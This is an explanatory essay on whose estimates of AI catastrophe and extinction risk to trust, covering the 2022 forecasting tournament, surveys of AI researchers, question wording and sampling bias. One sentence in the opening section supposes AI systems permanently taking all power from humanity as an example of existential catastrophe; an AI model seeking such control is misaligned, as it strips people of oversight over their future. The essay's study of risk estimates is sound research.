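# Choosing the relevant experts when estimates of AI catastrophe disagree

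## Why is it hard to say who the experts on AI catastrophe are?

Nobody can measure the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will kill a large part of humanity, so governments, researchers and campaigners who want a figure ask experts for one. The answer depends heavily on which experts they ask. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies how well people predict, held a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters estimated the probability of several kinds of global disaster. (Superforecasters are people with unusually good scores on short-run forecasting questions, most of them about geopolitics.) The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to the summary that Hadshar wrote with the institute. A government that wants to defer to "the experts" must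 therefore first decide which group it means.

The gap matters for policy because a tenfold difference in probability produces a tenfold difference in expected damage, as Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explains in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). A costly safety rule may pass a cost-benefit test that uses the specialists' estimate and fail one that uses the forecasters'. A similar problem has already arisen with biological risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study of whether faster science is worth its dangers, took its risk figures from the 2022 tournament, and its results changed a great deal depending on which group's figures it used.

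People who argue for a policy can also choose their experts to suit it, without saying anything false. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, appeals to a "broad consensus in the field" that the threat is significant. Its evidence includes a 2023 statement signed by hundreds of prominent people, a survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, and remarks by the heads of AI companies. It also cites Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20%. An opponent could cite the superforecasters and Yann LeCun, who shared that Turing Award. LeCun thinks the probability is effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

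### What the numbers refer to

A probability estimate is a person's degree of confidence written as a number. Someone who gives 3% thinks there is roughly a one-in-33 chance of extinction. The estimate can't be based on a count of past cases, because AI has never caused extinction.

A group's median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked from lowest to highest, and it can be very different from the mean, or ordinary average. In the 2023 survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 1,321 AI researchers answered one question about extinction or a comparably severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these figures with its own. A minority with very high answers raises the mean without changing the median. This makes the median the safer summary,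 but it hides the spread. A median of 5% is compatible with many people answering 1% and many answering 50%, so the "median expert" may not represent anyone else's view.

How the event is defined matters as much as the arithmetic. An AI catastrophe is an event caused by AI in which more than 10% of living people die within five years, which at today's population means more than 800 million deaths. AI extinction is an AI-caused fall in the human population to below 5,000, so it can count even if a few thousand people survive. Both definitions come from the 2022 tournament. Other writers use different thresholds. *Extinction of the human species* collects several for a global catastrophe, including one as low as 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage.

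An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or any other permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects or of its control over its future. The philosopher Toby Ord calls it "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". If AI systems permanently took all power but kept everyone alive and comfortable, that would be an existential catastrophe even though nobody died. The question in the 2023 survey was about something close to existential catastrophe, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The survey's 5% and the tournament specialists' 3% therefore answer different questions, so one cannot simply subtract them.

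Even within the tournament, the size of the disagreement depends on the event and on how it is measured. For AI catastrophe by 2100, the specialists' median was 12% and the superforecasters' was 2.13%. The specialists' median was less than six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe, but about eight times for extinction. In percentage points, the groups differed more on catastrophe, by nearly ten points, than on extinction, by less than three.

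Estimates also depend on assumptions about how fast AI will progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June of that year in which the median expert put the probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and at 10% if it progresses rapidly.

### The candidates

Most people probably think first of machine learning researchers, who publish technical work on AI systems whether or not they study the dangers, and who know how the systems work. Karger gives the argument for deferring to people like them: if AI is changing so quickly that only those at the frontier can follow it, outsiders' general good judgment won't make up for what they don't know. But a person can be good at building a system without having thought much about its effects on the world. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential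 Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts, found that many skilled people in machine learning had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about these ideas were also the least worried.

That finding seems to favour AI safety researchers, who work on preventing harm from advanced AI and so have at least studied the question. A sceptic will answer that knowing a field's concepts only helps if those concepts describe the world. In *Experts*, the philosopher Grundmann gives the example of Franz Gall, the founder of phrenology, who was never an expert on personality because nobody can read personality from the shape of a skull. Gall presumably knew more phrenology than anyone else alive at the time. Even if AI safety research doesn't resemble phrenology, familiarity with the field can't by itself show that its researchers judge the risk well.

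Superforecasters have a record of good calibration, meaning that their stated probabilities have matched how often events happened. Few specialists in any field have such a record. But most superforecasters know far less about AI than the other candidates do, and their record covers short-run questions.

Policy researchers and social scientists also have relevant expertise. Whether a dangerous system leads to mass death depends partly on regulators, armies and companies, including how they respond to early accidents, and computer scientists don't study these subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute included many policy researchers and social scientists in a panel it launched in 2025. *Introducing LEAP* lists 119 respondents from AI policy and 68 economists, alongside 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 60 superforecasters. The professional groups differed very little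 on the speed of AI progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between them reached statistical significance, not far above what chance would produce. But people who expect the same technology can still disagree about how dangerous it is.

The groups overlap, since a safety researcher may also publish in machine learning, and each group has famous members. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) distinguishes being an expert from having a reputation as one. Bengio and LeCun both have that reputation, and on neural networks they have plainly earned it. They share a prize, but Bengio puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and LeCun puts it at roughly zero, so an outsider can't use the prize to decide which of them to believe.

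### Why political theories need to recognise competence

Epistocracy means giving political power in proportion to knowledge or competence. In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund uses the word for rule by the wise and treats John Stuart Mill's milder proposal, which gives everyone at least one vote and the well educated more, as the hard case. An epistocrat worried about AI might give a panel of specialists a veto over the training of new systems, but would have to decide who sits on the panel. Estlund observes that even people who agreed that the wise should rule would have serious trouble identifying them.

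Epistemic democracy is the view that democracy is justified partly by its tendency to reach good decisions. One source of the idea is a remark of Aristotle's, which Estlund explains with an exam. The best student in a class would score higher in a team with the next best few than alone, even though adding them lowers the average ability. A democracy that includes everybody in the decision still has to identify experts when the question is technical. Voters and their representatives cannot work out the risk from AI for themselves, so they rely on advice. If they could not tell better advice from worse, there would be little reason to expect them to make good decisions about that risk. The public therefore has to recognise competence each time the question comes up, as the epistocrat has to when drawing up the constitution.

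### The circle

Suppose a minister knows little about AI and wants the best available estimate of the danger. Goldman would call the minister a novice, meaning someone who has no opinions on the subject or doesn't trust them enough to use them in judging between rival specialists.

1. The minister needs a rule for picking experts, such as "ask those who publish on AI" or "ask those who forecast well".
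2. These rules pick different people, who give different estimates, so the minister needs a reason to prefer one rule.
3. The usual reason for preferring a rule is that the people it picks tend to be right about the matter in hand.
4. To find out who tends to be right about AI catastrophe, the minister must already have a good estimate of the risk.
5. A good estimate of the risk is what the minister wanted the experts for.

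Goldman's own definition ties expertise to truth, which shows why the third step is so natural. He defines an expert as someone who holds a substantial body of true beliefs in a domain and can find true answers to new questions in it.

In many subjects, time breaks the circle at the fourth step. In Grundmann's example, only astronomers can predict which night a comet will appear, but anyone can look up that night and check. Forecasts of AI extinction can't be checked this way. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to reassess the forecasters, and if it hasn't happened by 2100, estimates of 3% and 0.38% will both have been reasonable. The minister can't solve the problem by asking which view most experts share, either. Grundmann argues that agreement among experts is good evidence, but a layperson who relies on it must already know who the experts are.

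Some rules for choosing experts may still be justified. The third step gives only the usual reason for a rule, and there may be others. Goldman thinks that indirect evidence about rival experts can sometimes help a novice. But the circularity makes it easy to assume the conclusion, and people do so in at least three ways.

The crudest way to choose experts is by what they conclude. Luisa Rodriguez describes this temptation in an interview with Karger. Rodriguez had looked forward to hearing from superforecasters, who seemed likely to be less biased than the specialists, but felt drawn back towards the specialists after learning that the superforecasters' estimates of some of the risks were lower than Rodriguez's own. Rodriguez rightly distrusted this reaction. Someone with independent grounds for thinking an answer wild can sometimes reasonably trust people less for giving it, but a novice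 has no such grounds.

Experts can also be chosen by their short-run forecasting accuracy, which can be scored without taking any view about AI. But this assumes that the question of AI catastrophe resembles the ones on which forecasters earned their scores, which is part of what the two sides disagree about. Many people who think the danger is high doubt that skill at forecasting elections and wars carries over to a technology without precedent. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay criticizing the whole practice of putting numbers on the risk, similarly argues that no class of past events tells us anything about losing control of a superintelligent system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also reports no correlation between the tournament participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential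 risk.

The third way is to rely on a field that people join because they already hold the belief. Someone who thinks the risk from AI is negligible will rarely make a career of reducing it, so high estimates among AI safety researchers partly reflect who chose to enter the field. A contributor to the online discussion *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* accepts that this selection is plausible but adds that it "cuts both ways". That seems right, because people who find the danger absurd have little motive to read the arguments for it. One would therefore expect the unworried to be less informed whichever side was right.

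This kind of selection can be very strong. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median audience member at a Harvard University event on AI risk arrived with an estimate in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers on a similar question. This doesn't show that the belief is false. Cardiologists also believed in heart attacks before they entered their field, but they can point to patients as evidence. Without a similar independent check, agreement within a self-selected field adds little to the reasons its members had for joining.

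A neutral criterion would avoid all three mistakes. This is a rule for choosing experts that both sides could accept before learning which side it favours. The closest idea in political philosophy is Estlund's condition that political authority be justifiable to the people under it in terms that none of them has qualified grounds to reject. Some grounds don't qualify, such as the complaint that an arrangement fails to make you king. But an objection can qualify even if it is mistaken, so the condition is hard to meet. If a worried person could sanely object that a rule ignores technical knowledge, the rule fails, even if that person turns out to be wrong about AI.

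Some rules for choosing experts are probably neutral between the two sides. Both could agree to exclude anyone caught misrepresenting evidence, which Grundmann counts among the signs that a supposed expert deserves no trust. But this would exclude only a few people and leave the rest of the dispute unresolved, since honest people hold every view on the question. Drawing names from a telephone directory would also be neutral, but it would be useless, so a good rule must also be connected with being right in a way that both sides accept. It is also hard now to choose a rule without knowing which side it favours, because the tournament's results are public and anyone who proposes to trust specialists, or forecasters, knows roughly what estimate that would give.

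## What happened when experts and superforecasters debated the risk in 2022?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 169 participants divided almost evenly between experts and superforecasters. In the summer of 2021, Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier research had identified the superforecasters, applied for funding to run it. Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which included a table of his personal estimates of the main threats to humanity. Many people cited that table, though it gave the opinion of one philosopher. Karger recalls in the interview by Rodriguez and Harris that he and Tetlock looked for a systematic survey of a large group of people on all the main risks and found none.

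An ordinary forecasting tournament collects probabilities, waits to see what happens and scores the participants. Three months before the 2022 tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that this method suits existential risk badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-run indicators of the long-run outcome are hard to find. The new tournament therefore also required participants to explain their forecasts and try to change each other's minds.

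### Recruitment and rules

The organisers advertised for participants in a public call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. They wanted people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks, and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. They also wrote to people in academic laboratories, companies and think tanks, and asked professional contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Two analysts independently sorted the applicants by publication record and work history, and a third settled disagreements.

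The organisers wanted the number of experts on each subject to roughly match the number of questions about it, so they took more AI specialists than, say, climate specialists. Twenty-three AI specialists answered a questionnaire afterwards, so at least that many took part. Only about ten of the experts were nuclear specialists. The "expert" medians for single risks therefore come from small groups. The superforecasters had earned their scores in Tetlock's earlier projects, over a year or two, on questions such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost.

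Every participant had to estimate the chances of catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and then answer a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions. The organisers spent about six months on the definitions, some of which ran to three pages, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to the end of humanity.

The work went through four stages:

1. Participants forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
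2. They joined teams of their own kind, experts with experts and superforecasters with superforecasters, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that experts and superforecasters argued with each other and revised again.
4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and made final changes.

Participants gave written reasons at every stage, more than five million words in all. Teammates voted for the most helpful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. For the short-run questions, the organisers set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 using a proper scoring rule, under which people expect to earn the most by stating what they really believe.

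A bonus for accurate forecasts about 2100 would come too late to motivate anyone. For the long-run questions, participants instead earned rewards for predicting what other people would say, and separately gave their own estimates without a reward. The organisers' main results use the unrewarded estimates, so someone could give a very high or very low number to make a point about AI without losing any reward.

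### The estimates

The table shows the final medians for 2100, from Rodriguez and Harris and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). The expert column covers specialists in each subject for AI and nuclear war, and all the experts for risks from any cause.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' |
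|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| AI extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Nuclear extinction | about 0.5% | about 0.07% | about 7 |
| Extinction from natural causes | about 0.004% | about 0.004% | about 1 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |

At one point in the interview, Karger gives 6% and 1% as the figures for extinction caused by AI, but they are for extinction from any cause.

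The superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, though they thought nuclear war was more likely to cause a catastrophe (4%, against 2.13% for AI). They placed nearly all of the danger from AI late in the century. Their median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.0001% (one in a million) by 2030 and 0.03% by 2050.

Karger had expected that the experts might give higher numbers for everything, perhaps because they were worse at handling small probabilities. But both groups gave nearly identical answers, about one in 25,000, for natural causes such as asteroid impacts and solar flares. The gap on AI therefore can't come from one group inflating or shrinking every small risk.

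The agreement about asteroids doesn't show that the two groups think alike, though. Anyone can look up estimates based on the long physical record of impacts, and two groups with quite different habits of mind would give the same answer if both took it from that record. The agreement also doesn't show whether specialists exaggerate the dangers of their own subject. The organisers had recruited people who studied AI, climate, disease and nuclear weapons, so few if any of those answering about asteroids specialised in them.

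### Disagreement inside each group

The members of each group did not broadly agree, which makes the gap between the two medians less meaningful. One participant has reported giving a 22% chance of extinction from AI during the tournament, seven times the AI specialists' median and nearly sixty times the superforecasters'. Another remembers a teammate who believed that no existential catastrophe could happen unless God decided to end the world.

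The AI specialists also disagreed among themselves. The fifth of them who best predicted other people's forecasts gave AI catastrophe a median probability of 3%, compared with 12% for the AI specialists as a whole and 2.13% for the superforecasters. That fifth is probably only a handful of people, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute, participants in both groups who were better at predicting others gave lower estimates of every risk.

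People who gave a high figure for AI also tended to give high figures for engineered diseases and nuclear war. This may mean that some people are more pessimistic than others, whatever the subject. Karger did not accept this as a criticism of the tournament, because the risks may be connected. If AI makes it easier to build biological weapons, someone worried about AI has a reason to worry about disease as well. The tournament's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

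The published statistics make this variety easy to miss. One reader noticed that the 95% confidence intervals for extinction from any cause looked narrow, with an upper end only two to five times the lower end, depending on the group. Another reader explained that these intervals describe only the median, so they can be narrow even when individuals differ enormously. The intervals do make it unlikely that the gap between the groups arose by chance when sampling from similar populations.

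Outside reviewers wanted more statistical work of this kind. The Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research, released two of the tournament report in the summer of 2024, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. It later had an AI model, Claude, compare the original report with the journal version. Claude judged that some changes may have responded to the evaluators, but that the authors had not adopted several major suggestions, including a request for further statistical metrics and inference. The Unjournal acknowledged that the evaluators or Claude might be wrong and invited the authors to reply.

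### Four months of argument

The organisers hoped that the two sides would move towards each other. At the first stage, when people forecast alone, the AI specialists' median for AI extinction by 2100 was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end these had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap roughly halved, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the ratio between the medians fell only from 12 to 8. Karger describes both ratios as roughly tenfold and did not think the two sides had converged much.

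Even the halving is hard to interpret. The change is statistically significant by the usual test, but that test assumes the forecasts are independent, and these people had spent months reading one another's arguments. The specialists may have responded to those arguments, or to news during those months that more people were taking AI safety seriously. Dropout also complicates the comparison, because 51% of the experts left, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If those who left differed from those who stayed, a group's median could change without anyone changing their mind. Karger called the dropout a big problem for measuring changes of belief but a small one for the final medians, because the people who left probably wouldn't have moved much anyway. His reason is a guess, since nobody recorded those people's later views.

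In their journal article on the tournament, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded that neither side changed the other's views much. They also found that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. They think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views when they have less reason to fear an embarrassing score.

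Some exchanges were unlikely to persuade anyone. Karger describes one in which an expert based a forecast on Ord's book, a superforecaster answered that this was only one philosopher's opinion, and the two went back and forth without progress. In other threads, people revised their forecasts after someone pointed out a fact they had overlooked. Karger read the conversations as the tournament ran and thought some were excellent, while others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand".

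Participants who wrote about the debate afterwards mostly blamed the format. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast and often waiting more than a week for a response, by which time they had forgotten the details. Their team was about a dozen people, mostly with anonymous usernames, and many of the team's notes looked hasty. Another participant had learned a lot from conversations elsewhere but doubted they had ever changed a belief in a comment thread, and kept wishing for calls. Other accounts were harsher. One participant saw forecasts that gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, even though anything that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2050. A biologist who thought the superforecasters underrated engineered diseases couldn't make the case properly, partly because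 the organisers restricted discussion of dangerous information. On AI, the biologist went along with everyone else's predictions.

Karger agreed that engagement was uneven, and said that a future tournament should have fewer questions and more structured debates. He added that critics can make this complaint about any study of busy people, and that no earlier study of these risks had got as much work out of its participants. A later study provides better evidence than Karger's impression. The institute brought together a smaller group to argue about AI alone, for perhaps 50 to 100 hours each, and again the sides barely converged. Poor discussion probably prevented some agreement in the 2022 tournament, but it doesn't look like the main reason such a large gap remained.

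Karger suspected that the two sides might agree more about what to do than about the probabilities. For example, they might differ tenfold on the risk and still both want AI companies to be liable for harm. The tournament's questionnaires offer some support for this. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the different risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. But when they asked how to divide $50 billion in a world that had spent nothing on any of these risks, the superforecasters ended up giving more to nuclear war than to AI. Still, people may accept a policy for AI without first settling whose estimate is right, at least when the policy is cheap.

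### Who took part and who stayed away

About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, said they had attended an effective altruism meetup. The movement tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members regard AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity. The organisers had advertised on the movement's forum. A critic could therefore argue that the tournament compared superforecasters with a group in which people already worried about AI were overrepresented, and that calling them "experts" obscured this.

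Karger largely accepted the point. The recruitment was "somewhat ad hoc", the experts were younger than most people would expect, and the result was a convenience sample, made up of people the organisers could reach who were willing to take part. Karger would have preferred to draw names from a defined list of perhaps 2,000 people. Readers would then know which population the sample came from, even if many of those invited refused. Without such a list, 3% is the median only for the AI specialists who joined this tournament, and it can't be adjusted to give the median for AI specialists in general.

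Bias may also have made the experts' median too low. Karger suggested that the most worried experts may have stayed away because they would rather spend 50 hours reducing the danger than forecasting it. He didn't think the effect was large, because the estimates resembled those from earlier surveys of experts. This is only mildly reassuring, since those surveys may have missed the same people.

Three superforecasters also declined to take part, telling Karger that they didn't think the risks were real, expected the experts to be wrong and wouldn't enjoy the questions. If others declined for the same reason without saying so, the superforecasters who took part were more worried than superforecasters generally. By themselves, the refusals in both groups would have made the tournament understate the gap between experts and superforecasters, while recruiting through effective altruism would have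 made it overstate the gap. Nobody has measured these effects well enough to say which is larger.

Personality may have played a part as well. A commenter on the announcement argued that joining was a much stranger decision for an expert than for a superforecaster, who is used to long forecasting exercises. The experts who signed up might therefore be unusually open to odd ideas, and so readier to accept that AI could end the world. The high dropout among experts fits this explanation, but it fits a shortage of time equally well. The commenter proposed a good test, which was to ask academics in unrelated subjects for the same commitment and see whether those who agree also give high estimates. That would show how much of the experts' worry comes from their knowledge of AI and how much from their personality.

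The background reading the organisers supplied may also have influenced the answers. One reader pointed out that the material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. The participant who gave 22% thought that others had treated Ord's 10% as the extreme position and hadn't wanted to go beyond it. If so, the material lowered worried people's estimates as well as raising unworried people's. It can't easily explain the gap, though, because the superforecasters had the same list and still finished far below nearly every estimate on it.

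### Whether people can state very small probabilities

The most serious doubt about the numbers comes from the organisers' own experiment with the general public. They asked several hundred people, recruited through an online survey service, about the same risks. The median answers were 2% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. Both were between the superforecasters' and the experts' answers. The organisers then showed these people eight or ten rare events with their true probabilities and asked again, this time for odds in the form "one in so many". The median fell to one in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, 600,000 times smaller than 2%, and to one in 15 million for extinction from any cause.

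People rarely have to tell one in a thousand from one in a million, so a small percentage may mean no more to them than "unlikely". Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said in a podcast interview that she was optimistic about AI and then put the probability of human extinction at about 15%. Comparisons with known risks can help. When Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American was to die of a bee or wasp sting, Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, Rodriguez changed the guess to one in 70,000, which is closer to the true figure of about one in 50,000.

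But examples can also mislead. When the organisers removed the rarest events from the list in a later experiment, they found that several people had been choosing whatever number was lowest, perhaps meaning only that the risk was tiny. The public's one in 30 million is therefore no more trustworthy than its 2%, and the original experiment mainly shows that many people have no settled number in mind. That experiment also added examples and switched from percentages to odds at the same time, and readers of the results disagreed about which change mattered more.

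By the time of the 2024 interview, the organisers hadn't repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts had thought about the question before and superforecasters work with probabilities all the time. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous, and invented an example in which switching to odds cut the superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold and the experts' ten thousandfold. The superforecasters' figure for AI extinction would then be about four in a million and the experts' about three in a million, and most of the disagreement would have come from how the organisers asked the question. People who have held a view for years would probably not move so far. Karger's team has since begun testing different ways of asking about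 rare events whose true frequency is known, such as deaths from lightning, so it can check which way gives more accurate answers.

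## How much does the estimate depend on who is asked?

Survey researchers call the defined list that Karger wanted for the 2022 tournament a sampling frame, a term that also covers a rule for finding people when no list exists. Two large surveys of AI researchers have used lists of published authors. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the research group AI Impacts wrote in 2023 to people who had published the year before at six leading AI conferences and journals. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) used a wider list of people who had posted AI papers on arXiv, a website where researchers share work before journals publish it.

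Other studies have looked for people who know about the dangers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts from many countries about 24 kinds of risk. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders in existential risk work, surveyed the people due to attend. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), launched in 2025, covers risk among many other subjects.

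| Who could be invited | Date | Answers | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at six AI conferences and journals | October 2023 | 1,321 | Probability of "future AI advances" causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| The same authors | October 2023 | 661 | Probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
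| The same authors | October 2023 | 655 | Probability of "future AI advances" causing the same outcome within the next 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| Authors of AI papers on arXiv | June–July 2024 | 3,718 | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |
| International AI experts | Late 2025 | 272 | Probability, for each of 24 risks, of harm such as more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years | Mean of 10% or more for 18 risks |
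| Summit attendees | February 2026 | 59 | Probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | Panel of 339 at launch | Probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| LEAP experts, superforecasters and public | May–June 2026 | Panels of 339, 60 and about 1,400 at launch | Probability that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 | Medians 62%, 70% and 35% |

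The fairest comparison across groups is between the summit attendees and the conference authors who answered the question with the 100-year limit. Both questions cover extinction and permanent disempowerment, and their deadlines are only about 23 years apart. The attendees' median was five times the authors' median of 5%, but the attendees' mean was less than two and a half times the authors' mean. The lowest estimate from any attendee was 5%.

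Some of this gap may come from the dates, since AI improved a great deal between October 2023 and February 2026. But the authors' medians were the same in 2022 and 2023, even though ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, so the choice of people probably explains most of the difference.

Most of the other rows don't allow this kind of comparison. LEAP's catastrophe question counts only deaths, while the summit's also counts permanent disempowerment. The arXiv paper gives no probabilities. The 272 experts judged events that could be hundreds of times smaller than an AI catastrophe.

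### The 2023 survey and its wording

AI Impacts found working email addresses for 18,459 authors and offered them payment, usually $50, to take part. It received 2,778 replies (15%). Each person got one of the three extinction questions at random, so the wording must explain any difference between the answers that is too large to be chance.

The median answer to the question about losing control of AI was 10%, twice that for the general question about AI advances. This is odd, because losing control is only one of the ways AI might cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. The gap between the two means, 3.2 percentage points, is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller 2022 survey had the same pattern. Perhaps people find an outcome more likely when they can picture how it would happen, and naming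 a specific cause helps them do that.

A fourth question asked everybody to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. "Extremely bad" had a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. That mean was no higher than on the extinction questions, even though the category covered extinction and anything else comparably terrible. People who would otherwise have given very high figures may have lowered them to leave room for the good outcomes.

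Wording made a much larger difference to the answers about timing. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks. Answers also depended on whether people were given years and asked for probabilities, or given probabilities and asked for years. On the question about tasks, the 50% date was 34 years away with the first format and 17 years away with the second.

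The estimates of extinction were fairly stable by comparison. But all three extinction questions asked for the probability of the same frightening outcome, and some critics object to that approach altogether. AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, to take part. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them took the viewpoint of people who already expect AI to bring disaster. He argued that this framing promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

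O'Donovan and colleagues make the related criticism that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain they are and how much they differ. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, has replied to many of the criticisms. Grace (2025) points out in *FAQ* that half the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. Grace also argues that governments can't avoid guessing how much good and harm a technology will do when they decide whether to regulate it or speed it up, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guesses.

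That is a good reason to ask researchers for their guesses, but it doesn't fully answer Dietterich. A question that names extinction may make people take the possibility more seriously than they otherwise would, whatever questions came before. Grace also concedes that the results don't show how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. Some respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments, so it is misleading to shorten the finding to "AI researchers think there is a 5% chance of extinction".

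Grace is less convincing on the suspicion that people write 5% when they mean something tiny. Grace argues that someone who believed the chance was one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. But members of the public in the tournament's experiment seem to have done something very similar, since they gave 5% but then a tiny fraction of that when they answered in odds. Grace replies that researchers have observed this effect only once. Authors who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave similar or slightly higher estimates than the rest, which is some evidence that further thought wouldn't make the others' figures fall sharply.

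### Who answered and who didn't

Refusals like Dietterich's can also bias the sample. If unworried researchers decline more often than worried ones, the results will exaggerate how worried the field is. In the comments under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano tried to estimate how large this effect could be. About 40% of respondents put the probability of extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more. Christiano considered the possibility that worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as unworried ones.

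Of every 100 respondents, 40 were worried, meaning they gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, and 60 were not. If worried researchers were three times as likely to answer the survey as the rest, dividing the 40 by three would correct for this and give a ratio of about 13 to 60 in the whole field. The true share of worried researchers would then be about 18%. The survey's 40% would be a serious overestimate, but nearly one researcher in five would still be worried.

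Grace doubts that the bias is anywhere near this large. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so most people couldn't have known that the survey would ask about extinction. About 15% of those who opened the survey and looked at the questions left without answering any. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Even if the 5% who dropped out were the least worried people, the median estimate would still be 5%.

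The best evidence that AI safety enthusiasts didn't produce the result comes from respondents who had hardly thought about the subject. AI Impacts asked people how much thought they had given to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Those who answered "very little" or "a little" had discussed it a few times at most, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. Only 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest.

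But this defence of the sample makes the answers less impressive as expert judgments. If people who can barely remember thinking about the question give the same median as everyone else, the 5% can't owe much to careful study of the risk. It may be a reasonable first guess from people who know the technology well, but a government that wanted the considered opinion of specialists would not get it from many of them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* suggests that people who know the arguments better are more concerned, but it measured familiarity with AI safety ideas, and people can think about the effects of AI for years without encountering those ideas.

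Higher payments might reduce the remaining doubt. A commenter on Grace's post proposed inviting 4,000 randomly chosen researchers and offering each, for example, $100. A smaller survey with a high response rate would be more informative about the whole field than a larger one that most people ignored. Grace agrees that paying some people much more than $50 would help measure the bias.

The survey is also getting old. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024. When a forum user asked for more recent results in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), Grace replied that they should be out soon. Grace's *FAQ* still listed them as coming soon in June 2026, so the series can't show how opinion has changed since the autumn of 2023.

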